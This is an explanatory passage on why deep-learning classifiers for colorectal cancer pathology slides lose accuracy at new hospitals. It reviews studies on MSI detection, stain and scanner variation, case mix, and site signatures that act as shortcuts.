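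| | Network, Dartmouth | Network, elsewhere | Local pathologists, Dartmouth | Local pathologists, elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy per type | 93.5% | 87.0% | 91.4% | 86.6% |
| Balanced accuracy | 86.8% | 77.7% | 80.7% | 78.4% |
| Slides given the right type | 87% | 74% | 80% | 73% |

By the simplest measure, the network lost about 13 percentage points, twice the headline figure. The share of hyperplastic polyps it recognised fell from 82.1% at Dartmouth to 60.3% elsewhere, and the share of tubular adenomas fell from 89.1% to 73.7%. Its results for the other two types held steady.

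This comparison is better controlled than the Dutch one. Dartmouth borrowed the outside slides and scanned them on the same scanner model as its own, and the same five Dartmouth pathologists chose the correct label for each slide in both groups by majority vote. The patients, tissue processing and staining still differed.

The outside slides may also have been harder. The five pathologists agreed slightly less on them (a kappa of 0.67 against 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The original diagnoses by local pathologists also matched the majority vote less often, as the table shows, but that may be because pathologists elsewhere draw the line between two polyp types differently from those at Dartmouth. Local pathologists at the outside institutions called 46.3% of the tubular adenomas tubulovillous or villous, which looks more like a difference in criteria than a series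 of mistakes. The network's scores fell 2 to 7 points more than the local pathologists' did, depending on the measure.

### A classifier that lost nothing

The best-known case in which accuracy did not fall is a classifier for microsatellite instability (MSI). In *Clinical-Grade Detection of Microsatellite Instability in Colorectal Tumors by Deep Learning*, Echle, Grabsch and colleagues (2020) pooled 6,406 patients from TCGA, DACHS (a study in south-western Germany), QUASAR (a British treatment trial) and NLCS (the Netherlands Cohort Study). Their network reached an AUROC of 0.92 in cross-validation on these patients and 0.95 on surgical specimens from 771 patients in Yorkshire, England, whom they had set aside for this test.

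Its uncertainty range was 0.92 to 0.96, so the rise may be due to chance, but there is no sign of a fall. With the threshold set to catch 95% of MSI tumours, specificity (the share of stable tumours that the classifier correctly clears) was also higher in Yorkshire, at 74% compared with 67% in development.

Echle and colleagues also trained a separate network on each collection and tested it on all four. The table gives the AUROCs, with the internal results in bold.

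| Tested on | Trained on TCGA (426 patients) | Trained on QUASAR (1,770) | Trained on DACHS (2,013) | Trained on NLCS (2,197) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCGA | **0.74** | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| QUASAR | 0.67 | **0.89** | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| DACHS | 0.81 | 0.68 | **0.92** | 0.80 |
| NLCS | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.82 | **0.90** |

All networks in a row were tested on the same patients, so differences between their scores don't reflect how hard those patients are to classify. On DACHS, networks trained elsewhere scored 0.11 to 0.24 lower than the network trained on DACHS. The gap was 0.13 to 0.22 on QUASAR and 0.08 to 0.13 on NLCS. Only on TCGA did the network trained on the same dataset have no clear advantage. That network had by far the fewest training patients, and they came from many hospitals.

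Most papers compare results within a column, but this is less reliable because some cohorts can be harder to classify than others. The network trained on TCGA scored 0.74 on TCGA and 0.81 on the German DACHS cohort. However, every network scored between 0.72 and 0.77 on TCGA, which suggests that the TCGA patients are harder to classify.

### Why did the Yorkshire result hold up?

The pooled network lost no accuracy in Yorkshire, while most networks trained on a single collection lost a lot elsewhere. The obvious difference is that the pooled network was trained on more patients and more varied data. Echle and colleagues trained networks on random samples of 500 to 5,500 pooled patients and tested them on 906 others. AUROC rose with sample size and levelled off at about 5,000 patients. Each sample mixed all four collections, so adding patients clearly helps even when variety stays about the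 same. But this was an internal test, and they didn't vary the number of collections while keeping the number of patients fixed, so it isn't clear how much of the Yorkshire result comes from variety. The training data also included 1,770 patients from a British trial, so the Yorkshire images may have differed less from the training data than images from a new country would.

The Yorkshire cohort may also have been slightly easier to classify, because it contained no stage IV cancers (those that have spread to distant organs). In development, the network's AUROC was 0.83 for stage IV cancers and 0.91 to 0.93 for earlier stages. But only about 10% of the development patients had stage IV disease, so leaving them out would probably raise the overall AUROC by about 0.01, which isn't enough to explain the result.

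Better labels are a more plausible reason. The Yorkshire laboratories tested tumours for all four of the main repair proteins, while QUASAR and NLCS, which supplied 62% of the development patients, tested for only two. Those collections would label a tumour missing only one of the other two proteins as stable, and a network that correctly flagged it would be marked wrong. The same network could therefore score higher in Yorkshire because fewer labels there were wrong.

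Test sets can differ in difficulty even when the training site plays no role. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal, 2026) tested whether MedGemma, a general medical model, could name the tissue in patches without being trained for the task. It got 38.2% right on a held-out tenth of NCT-CRC-HE-100K and 42.2% on CRC-VAL-HE-7K. A classifier trained on the first set could also score a few points higher on the second because the second is easier.

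Accuracy can also fall without a change of hospital. *SurGen* (2025), the paper that introduced the Scottish collection, describes an MSI classifier with an AUROC of 0.919 on validation patients and 0.832 on test patients, all from that collection. Researchers often choose the version of a model that does best on the validation patients, which makes that score too high, and small numbers of MSI tumours add chance variation. A fall of this size at a new hospital would therefore be weak evidence of a site effect on its own.

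A third possible explanation is that MSI is unusually easy to see. It often changes large parts of a tumour, so a classifier can miss some of the signs and still get the answer right. In *Ensemble learning of pathology foundation models for precision oncology* (2025), the same method was tested externally on TCGA and had an AUROC of 0.857 for MSI, 0.762 for mutations in the gene BRAF and 0.622 for mutations in KRAS. Survival is even harder to predict from a slide. In *Morphology-aware deep learning predicts colorectal cancer survival from whole-slide images* (2026), the best of the standard models trained on the Alliance cohort reached only 0.677 for five-year survival in SurGen.

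These low scores don't show a large loss, because a property that is barely visible in the images is hard to predict at the original hospital too. A strong signal can't fully explain the Yorkshire result either, because some networks trained on single collections lost more than 0.2 even though the signs of MSI were the same. Of the three explanations, the larger and more varied training data is the best supported, and cleaner labels probably helped too.

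The good result also applied only to surgical specimens. When Echle and colleagues tested the same network on biopsies from 1,531 other patients in the same Yorkshire programme, the AUROC was 0.78. A biopsy is a few small fragments from the surface of the tumour, and the network had trained only on tissue from operations. A network trained on the biopsies reached 0.89 in cross-validation, so the biopsies contained most of the information the first network had missed. For this classifier, switching from surgical specimens to biopsies within one region reduced performance far more than moving to a new region.

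### Results since 2025

Newer networks can still lose a lot of accuracy at a new hospital. In *STARC-9*, Subramanian, Jeyaraj and colleagues (2025) trained 17 networks, including several pathology foundation models, on NCT-CRC-HE-100K and tested them on 54,000 patches from 50 slides at Stanford University. Accuracy on the seven classes shared by the two datasets ranged from 62.6% to 84.3%. The best of the 17 scored 72.4% on 20,000 patches from 30 TCGA slides.

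They reported no internal result for these networks, but others have published very high ones on the same training set. *MSRANetV2* (2025), for example, describes a network with 99% accuracy in cross-validation on NCT-CRC-HE-100K. That figure is for a different network and covers all nine classes, and it is probably too high because patches from one slide can end up in both the training and the test data. The gap of 15 points or more is therefore only a rough estimate.

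Subramanian and colleagues also trained the same 17 networks on their own collection of 630,000 patches from about 200 Stanford patients. The best one scored 99.0% on the 50 new Stanford slides and 98.9% on the TCGA slides, so it lost almost no accuracy on slides from other hospitals. It had an advantage over the German-trained networks because the same team had prepared both its training patches and the TCGA test patches, probably using much the same rules to choose and label them.

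Scale may have put the German-trained networks at a further disadvantage. A Stanford patch covers 64 µm of tissue and a German one 112 µm. If both are resized to the same input size, nuclei look 75% wider in the Stanford patches than in the German patches used for training. The near-perfect scores also depend on patches that show only one tissue. The Stanford-trained network correctly classified a little over 85% of patches with mixed tissue, and the German-trained one 42%.

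*Systematic review and meta-analysis of deep learning for MSI-H in colorectal cancer* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2025) pooled results from 19 studies on MSI. Sensitivity is the share of MSI tumours that the classifier detects.

| | Internal | External |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, per patient | 88% | 93% |
| Specificity, per patient | 86% | 71% |
| AUROC, per patient | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Sensitivity, per image | 81% | 80% |
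| Specificity, per image | 82% | 54% |
| AUROC, per image | 0.84 | 0.71 |

None of the per-patient differences is statistically significant. Li and colleagues interpret the lower external specificity as a sign of overfitting, but sensitivity rose and AUROC barely changed, as would happen with a lower decision threshold. Ten of the 25 external datasets come from one 2022 study. On the DACHS patients, its classifier detected 205 of 210 MSI tumours but also flagged 1,199 of 1,829 microsatellite-stable ones, a trade-off that suits a screening test.

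The studies that counted images show a clearer loss of accuracy, with significant falls in specificity and AUROC. But the internal and external columns come from partly different studies, so comparing them doesn't show how the same set of classifiers performed at a new hospital.

The most recent review covers a simpler task, deciding whether a slide or patient has colorectal cancer. Yong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy of deep learning models for colorectal cancer detection*, screened 2,307 records and found only three studies that met their strict criteria. These studies supplied 14 test cohorts, 11 of them external. They estimated a sensitivity of 98.2% and a specificity of 95.9% across all 14 cohorts, and a specificity of 94.7% across the external cohorts alone.

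Simply adding up the cases gives a very different result. Sensitivity in the external cohorts was still 98.8%, but specificity was 78.0%. In the three internal cohorts, specificity was at least 98%, based on the published counts. Nearly all of this difference comes from one external study, Yuan (2024), in which the classifier flagged 398 of 1,254 benign slides. Its figures are for slides, while those for the other cohorts are for patients. The remaining ten external cohorts all come from Wang (2021), and the published counts put their specificity at 95% or higher.

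Wang's study supplied 12 of the 14 cohorts, so the pooled figures mostly describe one research programme. Yong and colleagues rated the study at high risk of bias both for how it selected patients and for how it ran the classifier, and they couldn't tell whether training data had leaked into its tests. Yuan's study was the only one of the three with a low risk of bias in every category, and it had the lowest specificity, 68.3%. The review includes no internal result for Yuan's classifier, so it can't show how much of the low specificity came from the change of hospital.

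## Is it the stain, the scanner or the patients?

Comparing two hospitals can't show whether the stain, the scanner or the patients caused a drop in accuracy, because all three differ between hospitals, as does tissue handling. If a classifier is 12 points less accurate at hospital B than at hospital A, the scanner could account for the whole drop, or the stain could lower accuracy by 20 points while easier cases raise it by 8. Adding more hospitals doesn't help much if each has its own laboratory and scanner.

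Researchers therefore hold some factors fixed and vary the others.

| Design | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Paired rescans (one slide, several scanners) | scanner | patient, tissue, section, stain |
| Neighbouring sections stained in different laboratories | stain and, slightly, the cells in view | patient, fixation, scanner |
| Simulated staining (software recolours a scan) | colour | everything else |
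| Slides from several hospitals, all on one scanner | patients, tissue handling, stain | scanner |
| Two laboratories' slides from the same patients | section, stain, scanner | patients |
| Patients matched between hospitals | tissue handling, stain, scanner | the patient characteristics used for matching |

Some studies remove differences between scanners. In *Impact of rescanning and normalization on convolutional neural network performance*, a study of prostate cancer, researchers rescanned slides from two external test sets on a single Philips scanner. If a classifier still does worse on such slides than on slides from its training hospital scanned on the same scanner, the cause must be the patients, the tissue handling or the stain. Other studies vary the patients and the images separately. *Evaluating Computational Pathology Foundation Models for Prostate Cancer Grading under Distribution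 Shifts* (2024) describes one test in which the appearance of the slides changes and another in which only the share of each cancer grade changes.

Ordinary slide collections sometimes partly separate the effects of stain, scanner and patients. *Causal debiasing for unknown bias in histopathology* describes colorectal cancer slides from four sources. The Mayo Clinic stained and scanned its own slides and also scanned a set stained by a Seattle centre, while the other two institutions each stained and scanned their own. If a classifier performed worse on the Seattle slides than on the Mayo slides, the scanning site would probably not be the cause, because Mayo scanned both sets. A drop at either of the other two institutions could come from the stain, the scanner or the patients.

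### Changing only the stain

Schoenpflug and colleagues changed the stain in software. They first measured the stains in PLISM, a public set of samples from 46 human tissue types that its creators stained under 13 protocols and scanned on seven scanners. From it they picked four stains to imitate: the palest, the darkest, the one whose two dyes are most similar in colour and the one whose dyes differ most. They then measured the stain of every test slide, recoloured each slide to match each of the four references and ran the classifier again.

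The recolouring relies on the way dye absorbs light. If *I* is the brightness of a pixel in one colour channel and *I*₀ is the brightness of clear glass, usually 255, the optical density is

OD = −log(*I*/*I*₀)

Optical densities add up where dyes overlap, so the three densities of a pixel are approximately

OD ≈ *i*_H **s**_H + *i*_E **s**_E + *i*_R **s**_R

Here **s**_H and **s**_E are the colours of haematoxylin and eosin, *i*_H and *i*_E are the amounts of each dye, and the last term is the remainder not due to either dye. To make a slide paler, the program scales down the amounts but keeps the dye colours. Halving the dye in a nucleus with a red value of 64 raises that value to 128. To change the hue, the program replaces the dye colours and keeps the amounts. Nuclei and glands stay where they are, so any change in the AUROC comes from colour.

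Schoenpflug and colleagues applied the protocol to 306 MSI classifiers. They trained 300 of them on TCGA slides, 100 with each of three pathology foundation models, and varied the random starting weights, how the patients were split and which hospitals were included. The other six were public models, including the one by Wagner and colleagues. They tested the classifiers on 738 patients from SurGen.

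On the slides as originally stained, the classifiers' AUROCs ranged from 0.769 to 0.911. The abstract describes this as the range across models and staining conditions, but it must cover only one stain, because two classifiers reached 0.920 on darkened slides. Almost all of the range therefore reflects differences between classifiers. The effect of staining can be measured by the gap between each classifier's best and worst AUROC over the five staining conditions. This gap was 0.007 for the least sensitive classifier and 0.079 for the most sensitive. The larger gap is a little over half the difference between the best and worst classifiers on the original stain.

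| Simulated stain | Median change in AUROC | Largest fall | Classifiers that did best with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | – | – | 65 |
| Pale | −0.005 | −0.045 | 30 |
| Dark | +0.001 | −0.044 | 127 |
| Dyes more distinct in colour | −0.001 | −0.032 | 51 |
| Dyes more similar in colour | −0.006 | −0.078 | 33 |

Differences in staining hardly affect a typical classifier's performance. The largest drops occur when the two dyes look alike, probably because nuclei then stand out less from the surrounding tissue.

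More accurate classifiers tended to be slightly more robust to staining. The correlation between the AUROC and the staining gap, where a smaller gap means greater robustness, was −0.28 (the abstract gives −0.22). But this accounts for only 5% to 8% of the variation in the gap. The correlation was stronger for classifiers built on the foundation model UNI2-h (−0.51) and indistinguishable from zero for those built on H-Optimus-1. Ten classifiers combined an AUROC above 0.90 with a gap below 0.03. Their AUROCs ranged only from 0.902 to 0.911, while their gaps ranged from 0.009 to 0.024, so the gap is more useful than the AUROC for choosing among them.

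These figures may understate the damage from a real change of stain. The program moves every slide to the same target, which removes some of the variation between batches that a real laboratory would have. That uniformity could partly explain why so many classifiers did best on darkened slides. AUROC also stays the same when a shift raises or lowers all scores together, and Schoenpflug and colleagues list the stability of the scores themselves as future work. The two-dye model fits blood, dead tissue and pigment poorly.

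### Changing only the scanner

The largest scanner effect in colorectal tissue comes from Kuritcyn, Kletzander and colleagues (2024), in *Towards interactive AI-authoring with prototypical few-shot classifiers in histopathology*. They trained networks to recognise seven tissue classes on 92 slides from Erlangen, Germany, all scanned on one scanner. They then scanned 30 other Erlangen slides on that scanner and four others, and once by hand using a camera on an ordinary microscope with deliberately poor settings. They aligned the scans so that they could transfer the tissue labels between them, which meant each network was tested on the same tissue with the same labels every time.

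A standard convolutional network lost 41 points of accuracy on average when the scanner changed. A few-shot network, which compares each patch with stored examples of every class, lost 25. Both averages include the poor manual scans, but even if accuracy on those had dropped by 100 points, the average loss on the four automated scanners would still have been 26 points for the standard network and 6 for the few-shot network.

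The original networks failed because they had learned what tissue looks like on one machine, not because the scans lacked the information needed to identify the tissue. When Kuritcyn and colleagues randomly varied colour and sharpness during training, both kinds of network reached about 90% on all the automated scanners.

Scanner effects also depend on the task. In Khan, Janowczyk and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of scanner variability on lymph node segmentation in computational pathology*, the task was to outline lymph nodes, which pathologists search for spread of colorectal cancer. The team scanned 100 slides containing 276 nodes on four scanners, and two pathologists drew the node boundaries on all 400 scans. The study compared three methods:

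- a threshold, which marks every pixel with more than a set amount of haematoxylin;
- active contours, in which a curve moves until it settles on the edge of a region rich in haematoxylin;
- a U-Net, a convolutional network that labels every pixel.

The score was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every pixel is right and about 0 for guessing. The threshold scored 0.81. Active contours, an older technique that needs no training images, scored 0.87. The U-Net scored 0.86 or 0.87, but it needed training methods designed to reduce differences between scanners. Lymph nodes are packed with dark nuclei, and a change of scanner probably affects their outline less than the finer patterns that distinguish, say, stroma from muscle. The four figures are overall scores, so they don't separate the effect of changing the scanner from the difficulty of the task.

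MSI classifiers can be very stable between scanners. *Validation of MSIntuit as an AI-based pre-screening tool for MSI detection* (Saillard, Dubois and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial classifier on slides from 600 consecutive patients, scanned on both a Philips and a Ventana machine. Most of the research team worked for the company that makes the classifier. On the 536 slides that passed the quality check on both machines, the AUROC was 0.88 on each. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.98 and differed by only 0.01 on average. Three other methods, run on the same pairs of scans, had correlations of 0.82, 0.70 and 0.58, so the stability comes from this classifier rather than from the task of detecting MSI.

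Even so, when the tool decided whether patients needed a further MSI test, about 9% got a different answer on the other scanner (kappa 0.82; percentage calculated from the published counts). Many scores are close to the threshold of 0.20, so a small shift can change the decision. But most of this disagreement may be ordinary scanning noise. When Saillard and colleagues scanned 30 slides eight times on the Philips machine alone, agreement was also 0.82 (by a related measure for more than two sets of decisions).

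### Stable ranking, shifting probabilities

The clearest evidence that a scanner can affect a classifier even when its AUROC stays stable comes from breast cancer. For *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) scanned 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital on five machines. They trained classifiers on TCGA breast slides to predict tumour grade and the status of three receptors that guide treatment. The classifiers used features from 13 pathology models and one network trained on photographs.

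AUROCs were mostly similar across scanners, although for tumour grade they were consistently lower on one machine that scans at 20× magnification. But for most pairs of scanners, the predicted probabilities for the same slides were systematically higher on one than on the other. This shift depended on the feature model as well as the scanner. Predictions were almost identical for two scanners of the same type, so random scanning noise is an unlikely explanation for the shift.

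Thiringer and colleagues call this a calibration problem, but they compare predictions between scanners rather than with observed frequencies. The two are connected because if a classifier predicts an average risk of 30% for a group of patients on one scanner and 40% for the same group on another, at most one of those averages can match the true share. A fixed threshold will also flag different patients on each scanner. Agreement between the five scanners, measured by kappa, ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85 depending on the model and the task. A high kappa isn't always a good sign. Only 8.8% of the tumours were positive for the receptor HER2, and the network trained on photographs had high agreement across scanners on this task mainly because it classified nearly all of them as negative.

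Saillard and colleagues' colorectal results show that such shifts can be small, but cover only one product and two scanners. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), a paper on training with paired rescans, cites the breast study as a warning that these shifts could move patients across thresholds for diagnosis, prognosis or biomarker triage.

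### Does the stain or the scanner change colour more?

To compare the effects of staining and scanning directly, researchers need to scan every stained slide on every scanner. Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology*, did this for 14 kinds of soft tissue tumour, none of them colorectal. They cut 30 neighbouring sections from one block of each tumour, sent one section to each of 30 British hospital laboratories for staining, and scanned all the returned slides on three machines. When they extracted the colours of the two dyes from each image, the images grouped mainly by scanner rather than by laboratory.

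Results on PLISM, which also combines every stain with every scanner, seem to show the opposite. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias*, unmodified foundation models had to find the same piece of tissue among 256 candidates. They succeeded 75% to 98% of the time when only the scanner differed, and 56% to 83% when only the stain did. Part of that gap is an artefact of the design, because the same section can be scanned on two scanners, while comparing two stains requires neighbouring sections, which don't contain exactly the same cells.

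Schoenpflug and colleagues' measurements on PLISM help to reconcile the two, because they suggest that scanners affect the hue more and laboratories affect the depth of the nuclear stain more. The angle between the dye colours varied about twice as much between scanners as between stains (a standard deviation of 3.7° against 1.9°), while the amount of haematoxylin varied more between stains (0.56 against 0.47). For eosin, Schoenpflug and colleagues name the scanner as the stronger influence, though their own figures show slightly more variation between stains (0.28 against 0.25). Chai and colleagues grouped their images by dye colour alone, so they would have missed a laboratory that simply stains darker.

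Chai and colleagues call the scanner a dominant source of lost performance, yet their best classifiers still lost 6% to 10% on slides that 74 institutions had stained and a single type of scanner had digitised. The scanner can't explain that loss, but the stain, the patients or both could, because both differed.

### Patients and tissue handling

Kuritcyn and colleagues tested the networks they had trained with varied colours on images from other hospitals. Overall accuracy held up, but the networks recognised a smaller share of tumour patches.

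| Source of slides | Accuracy, standard network | Tumour recognised | Accuracy, few-shot network | Tumour recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erlangen (training hospital) | 93.0% | 95% | 92.2% | 94% |
| Regensburg | 94.6% | 85% | 93.7% | 73% |
| Frankfurt | 95.0% | 87% | 93.3% | 91% |
| TCGA | 91.0% | 70% | 91.1% | 75% |

The networks did worst on slides with tumour types that were rare in the training set, such as mucus-producing cancers with signet-ring cells, whose nuclei are pushed to one side. This is evidence that case mix, the proportions of different kinds of patient and tumour, affects performance. The comparison doesn't measure that effect cleanly, because the other hospitals' staining also differed and only 13 of the Regensburg slides contained tumour.

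Case mix can lower a result even if the classifier does equally well on each type of tumour everywhere. As a hypothetical example, take a network that recognises 95% of common tumour tissue and 50% of a rare type. At a hospital where the rare type makes up 5% of tumour patches it finds 93% of them, and where the rare type makes up 30% it finds 82%. To check for this, a researcher can recompute the home result with the other hospital's proportions:

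expected result = Σ_g *w*_g *r*_g

where *r*_g is the result for group *g* at home and *w*_g is that group's share at the other hospital. Any further loss must have another cause. The method works only for characteristics that both hospitals record.

The choice of tissue within a tumour also matters. For 200 of their patients, Saillard and colleagues also scanned slides from other blocks of the same tumour. Specificity was 15 points higher when they used each tumour's slide with the least mucus rather than the one with the most, and 10 points higher when they used the slide with the most tumour rather than the one with the least. Mucus is a sign of MSI, so a stable tumour with a lot of it is easy to mistake for an unstable one. Changing the scanner raised the same classifier's specificity by one point, from 46% to 47%. Results could therefore differ more between hospitals that choose blocks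 differently than between hospitals that use different scanners.

Switching from surgical specimens to biopsies is a more drastic change of sample. In Yorkshire, the AUROC of Echle and colleagues' MSI classifier was 0.95 on surgical specimens and 0.78 on biopsies. The biopsies came from different patients, but training on biopsies recovered most of the loss, so case mix can probably explain only part of it. The amount of tumour on the slide may also contribute. Saillard and colleagues exclude slides with less than 6 mm² of tumour, which removes about 5% of those from the Ventana scanner. Without that rule, the AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.86.

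The effect of fixation is the hardest to isolate, because none of these experiments varies fixation alone. A researcher could do so by cutting one surgical specimen into pieces, leaving them in formalin for different lengths of time and treating them identically afterwards. Altering images with software can't easily replace this experiment, because poor fixation changes the cells themselves. Saillard and colleagues also point out that the antibody test for MSI needs excellent fixation, so at a hospital that fixes tissue badly, both the image and the label used to score the classifier may be wrong.

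### How far can the causes be ranked?

For MSI, the type of specimen affects performance most. Moving from surgical specimens to biopsies lowered AUROC by 0.17, while the worst simulated stain lowered it by about 0.08 for the most sensitive of 306 classifiers and by less than 0.01 for the typical one. The choice of block probably ranks next, at least for specificity. The scanner ranks last for the one commercial classifier, but results from weaker methods on the same slides show that this may not hold for other classifiers. The ranking is provisional because the biopsy result comes from an older network than most of the staining results.

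When classifiers label tissue in image patches, the scanner alone can matter more than any other factor if all the training images come from one machine. Ciompi and colleagues recovered almost 25 points by recolouring German patches, which is consistent with this, although stain and scanner both differed there. In Kuritcyn and colleagues' data, the losses that remain once training includes varied colours are mostly in tumour tissue, and unfamiliar tumour types explain at least some of them. Fixation and section thickness cannot be ranked in either case because none of these studies isolates them.

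All of these comparisons change one factor at a time, so they miss interactions. In another hypothetical example, a classifier has 92% accuracy at home, 90% with a new stain and 89% with a new scanner. If the effects simply added up, it would have 87% with both. If it actually has 75%, the missing 12 points are an interaction:

*A*(new stain, new scanner) − *A*(new stain, old scanner) − *A*(old stain, new scanner) + *A*(old stain, old scanner) = 75 − 90 − 89 + 92 = −12

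Pale nuclei could cause such an effect if they stay visible on one scanner but fade into the background on another. Kuritcyn and colleagues rescanned slides from a single laboratory, and Schoenpflug and colleagues recoloured scans from a single scanner model, so neither experiment could detect this effect. Hou and Huang (2026) likewise note in *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* that their own paired rescans can't test differences in staining, sectioning or slide preparation.

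Their results suggest that a scanner doesn't affect all slides equally. They took 48 slides, not identified as colorectal, and used some regions to predict how a change of scanner would alter the features of another region. Predictions were better when the regions came from the same slide than when they came from different slides on the same scanner. This advantage made up only 6% to 9% of the total correction, so most of the scanner's effect was common to all slides. Differences in tissue between slides may explain part of the advantage. Interactions between the scanner and the patients could be larger. If a tumour type was rare in training, its scores may lie close to the classifier's threshold, and a scanner effect too small to change the results for common tumours could make the classifier miss it.

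## Why do classifiers learn to recognise the hospital?

A classifier can also fail at a new hospital because it has partly learned to recognise the old ones. Training reinforces any pattern that predicts the label, including the look of a particular hospital's slides. If one hospital sends mostly MSI tumours and another mostly stable ones, the shade of each hospital's eosin predicts MSI. Image features that reveal where a slide came from are called a site signature. A site signature often becomes a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

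Site signatures are probably also easy to learn. The stain colours every patch of a slide, whereas pools of mucus or clusters of lymphocytes appear in only some patches of an MSI tumour.

### A classifier that reads only colour

Suppose hospitals A and B each supply 200 slides, of which 80% are positive at A and 20% at B. The two laboratories stain differently, so a classifier that uses only stain colour learns to call every slide from A positive and every slide from B negative. It classifies 160 of the 200 slides from each hospital correctly. If the slides are split at random, so that both hospitals appear in the training and test data, its accuracy is about 80%.

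Hospital C stains its slides like A, but only 15% of them are positive. The classifier calls every slide positive and scores 15%.

| Test | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B together | 80% | 80% | 0.80 |
| A alone | 80% | 50% | 0.50 |
| C | 15% | 50% | 0.50 |

The classifier can't rank two slides from the same hospital, so its AUROC at A alone is 0.5. The pooled AUROC of 0.80 comes entirely from comparing slides from different hospitals. Balancing the classes across the whole training set is the usual remedy when they are unequal, but it would change nothing here because exactly half of the 400 slides are already positive.

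Most real classifiers combine a shortcut with genuine signs in the tissue. If those signs are equally informative at every hospital, Bayes' rule gives

odds(positive | tissue, hospital) = LR(tissue) × odds(positive | hospital)

where the likelihood ratio LR is how many times more common this tissue pattern is in positive cases than in negative ones. Take a slide whose tissue favours a negative label by 3 to 1, so LR = 1/3. At A, the odds of a positive case are 4 to 1 before anyone looks at the tissue and 4/3 afterwards, a probability of 57%. At B the same tissue gives 8%. Both answers are correct for those hospitals, so nothing in the training data discourages the network from using the stain. At C the correct probability is 6%, but a classifier that takes the slide for one of A's still answers 57%.

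If the tissue favoured a negative label by 100 to 1 instead, the classifier would give a 4% probability of a positive label at C, where the correct figure is 0.2%, and the slide would still count as negative. The shortcut is therefore most likely to change the label when the evidence in the tissue is weak.

### Can a network tell hospitals apart?

Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, tested this on TCGA slides from over 3,000 patients with one of six cancers: breast, colorectal, kidney, head and neck, and two types of lung cancer. The hospitals differed in their patients as well as their slides. Tumour stage, for example, varied between hospitals in all six cancers.

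A convolutional network learned to identify the hospital from patches of tumour 302 µm wide. Its average AUROC for telling each hospital from the rest ranged from 0.964 for squamous lung cancer to 0.998 for kidney cancer.

Differences between patients explain only part of this. A second network, which received clinical details such as age and stage but no images, had an average AUROC of 0.623. Its highest was 0.781, for colorectal cancer. Clinical details are therefore fairly useful for predicting where a colorectal tumour came from, though much less useful than images.

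Correcting the colours didn't stop classifiers from recognising the hospital. The AUROC for identifying it stayed above 0.85 for every cancer and every correction method, including conversion to greyscale, which lowered it most. For colon slides, *Deep feature batch correction using ComBat for machine learning applications* reports an AUROC above 0.95, with almost no change after Macenko normalisation.

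Texture is one reason a hospital's signature persists in its images. Howard and colleagues measured how the grey values of neighbouring pixels relate to each other. In breast cancer slides, these measures differed more between hospitals than the colour statistics did, even after normalisation. Variation in focus, compression or section thickness could cause such texture differences, which recolouring doesn't remove.

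To compare the influence of staining and biology, Howard and colleagues created an artificial site signature in breast cancer slides from a single hospital, the University of Pittsburgh. No colorectal version of the experiment seems to exist. A network had to distinguish 23 target slides from 46 others, all from tumours with the oestrogen receptor, whose presence or absence is fairly easy to predict from H&E images. Among the targets, the researchers varied the share of tumours without the receptor and the share of slides whose hue, saturation and brightness had been changed by at most 5%. Each share ranged from 0% to 100%.

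When all the targets had the colour change, the AUROC was 1.00, and it was still at least 0.934 after normalisation. The network also found the targets more easily as more of them lacked the receptor, but this steady relation disappeared once many slides had the colour change. Howard and colleagues conclude that biology probably has minimal influence where staining differs significantly. They also take the similarity between these AUROCs and those for real hospitals as a sign that technical differences are the main reason networks can identify the hospital. That inference is weaker, because software changes colour more uniformly than a real laboratory does and a single receptor can't represent all the ways in which patients differ.

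### How much do predictions depend on it?

Howard and colleagues then trained networks to predict 58 properties of patients and tumours, using two forms of cross-validation. In the standard form, slides from one hospital could appear in both the training and test data. In preserved-site cross-validation, all slides from a hospital stayed in the same fold, and an optimisation program grouped the hospitals so that the folds had similar shares of each class.

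Keeping the hospitals apart lowered the AUROC by 0.069 on average. The changes ranged from a rise of 0.042 to a fall of 0.291. Of the 56 properties that the networks could predict with the hospitals mixed, 51 had a lower AUROC with them apart, and the networks could no longer predict 20 of them significantly better than chance. These are the reported colorectal falls:

| Property | Patients | AUROC, hospitals mixed | AUROC, hospitals apart |
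|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation in the gene RNF43 | 556 | 0.688 | 0.494 |
| Age | 541 | 0.605 | 0.479 |
| Genetic ancestry | 483 | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| Mucinous (mucus-rich) tumour type | 578 | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Predictions of MSI and of mutations in the gene BRAF held up without a substantial fall.

A shortcut may explain only part of a fall in this test. When hospitals are kept apart, the network is also tested on unfamiliar stains and scanners, so even a classifier that used only genuine tissue features would probably lose some accuracy. The average fall of 0.069 combines both effects.

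One result does separate them, though it concerns breast cancer. The University of Chicago was the only hospital in the breast collection where most patients had African ancestry. Networks trained with slides from Chicago wrongly predicted African ancestry for Chicago patients more often than networks trained without those slides. Unfamiliar images can't explain this, because they would have caused more errors in the networks trained without Chicago's slides. The errors would be expected if the networks had learned to associate the appearance of Chicago's slides with African ancestry. But the test included only 20 patients, three of whom had European ancestry.

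The colorectal results need extra caution because fewer hospitals contributed, which made balanced folds harder to form. Seven of the 58 properties had seriously uneven folds, and all seven were colorectal. Howard and colleagues suggest that the uneven folds could explain the lower score for mucinous tumours.

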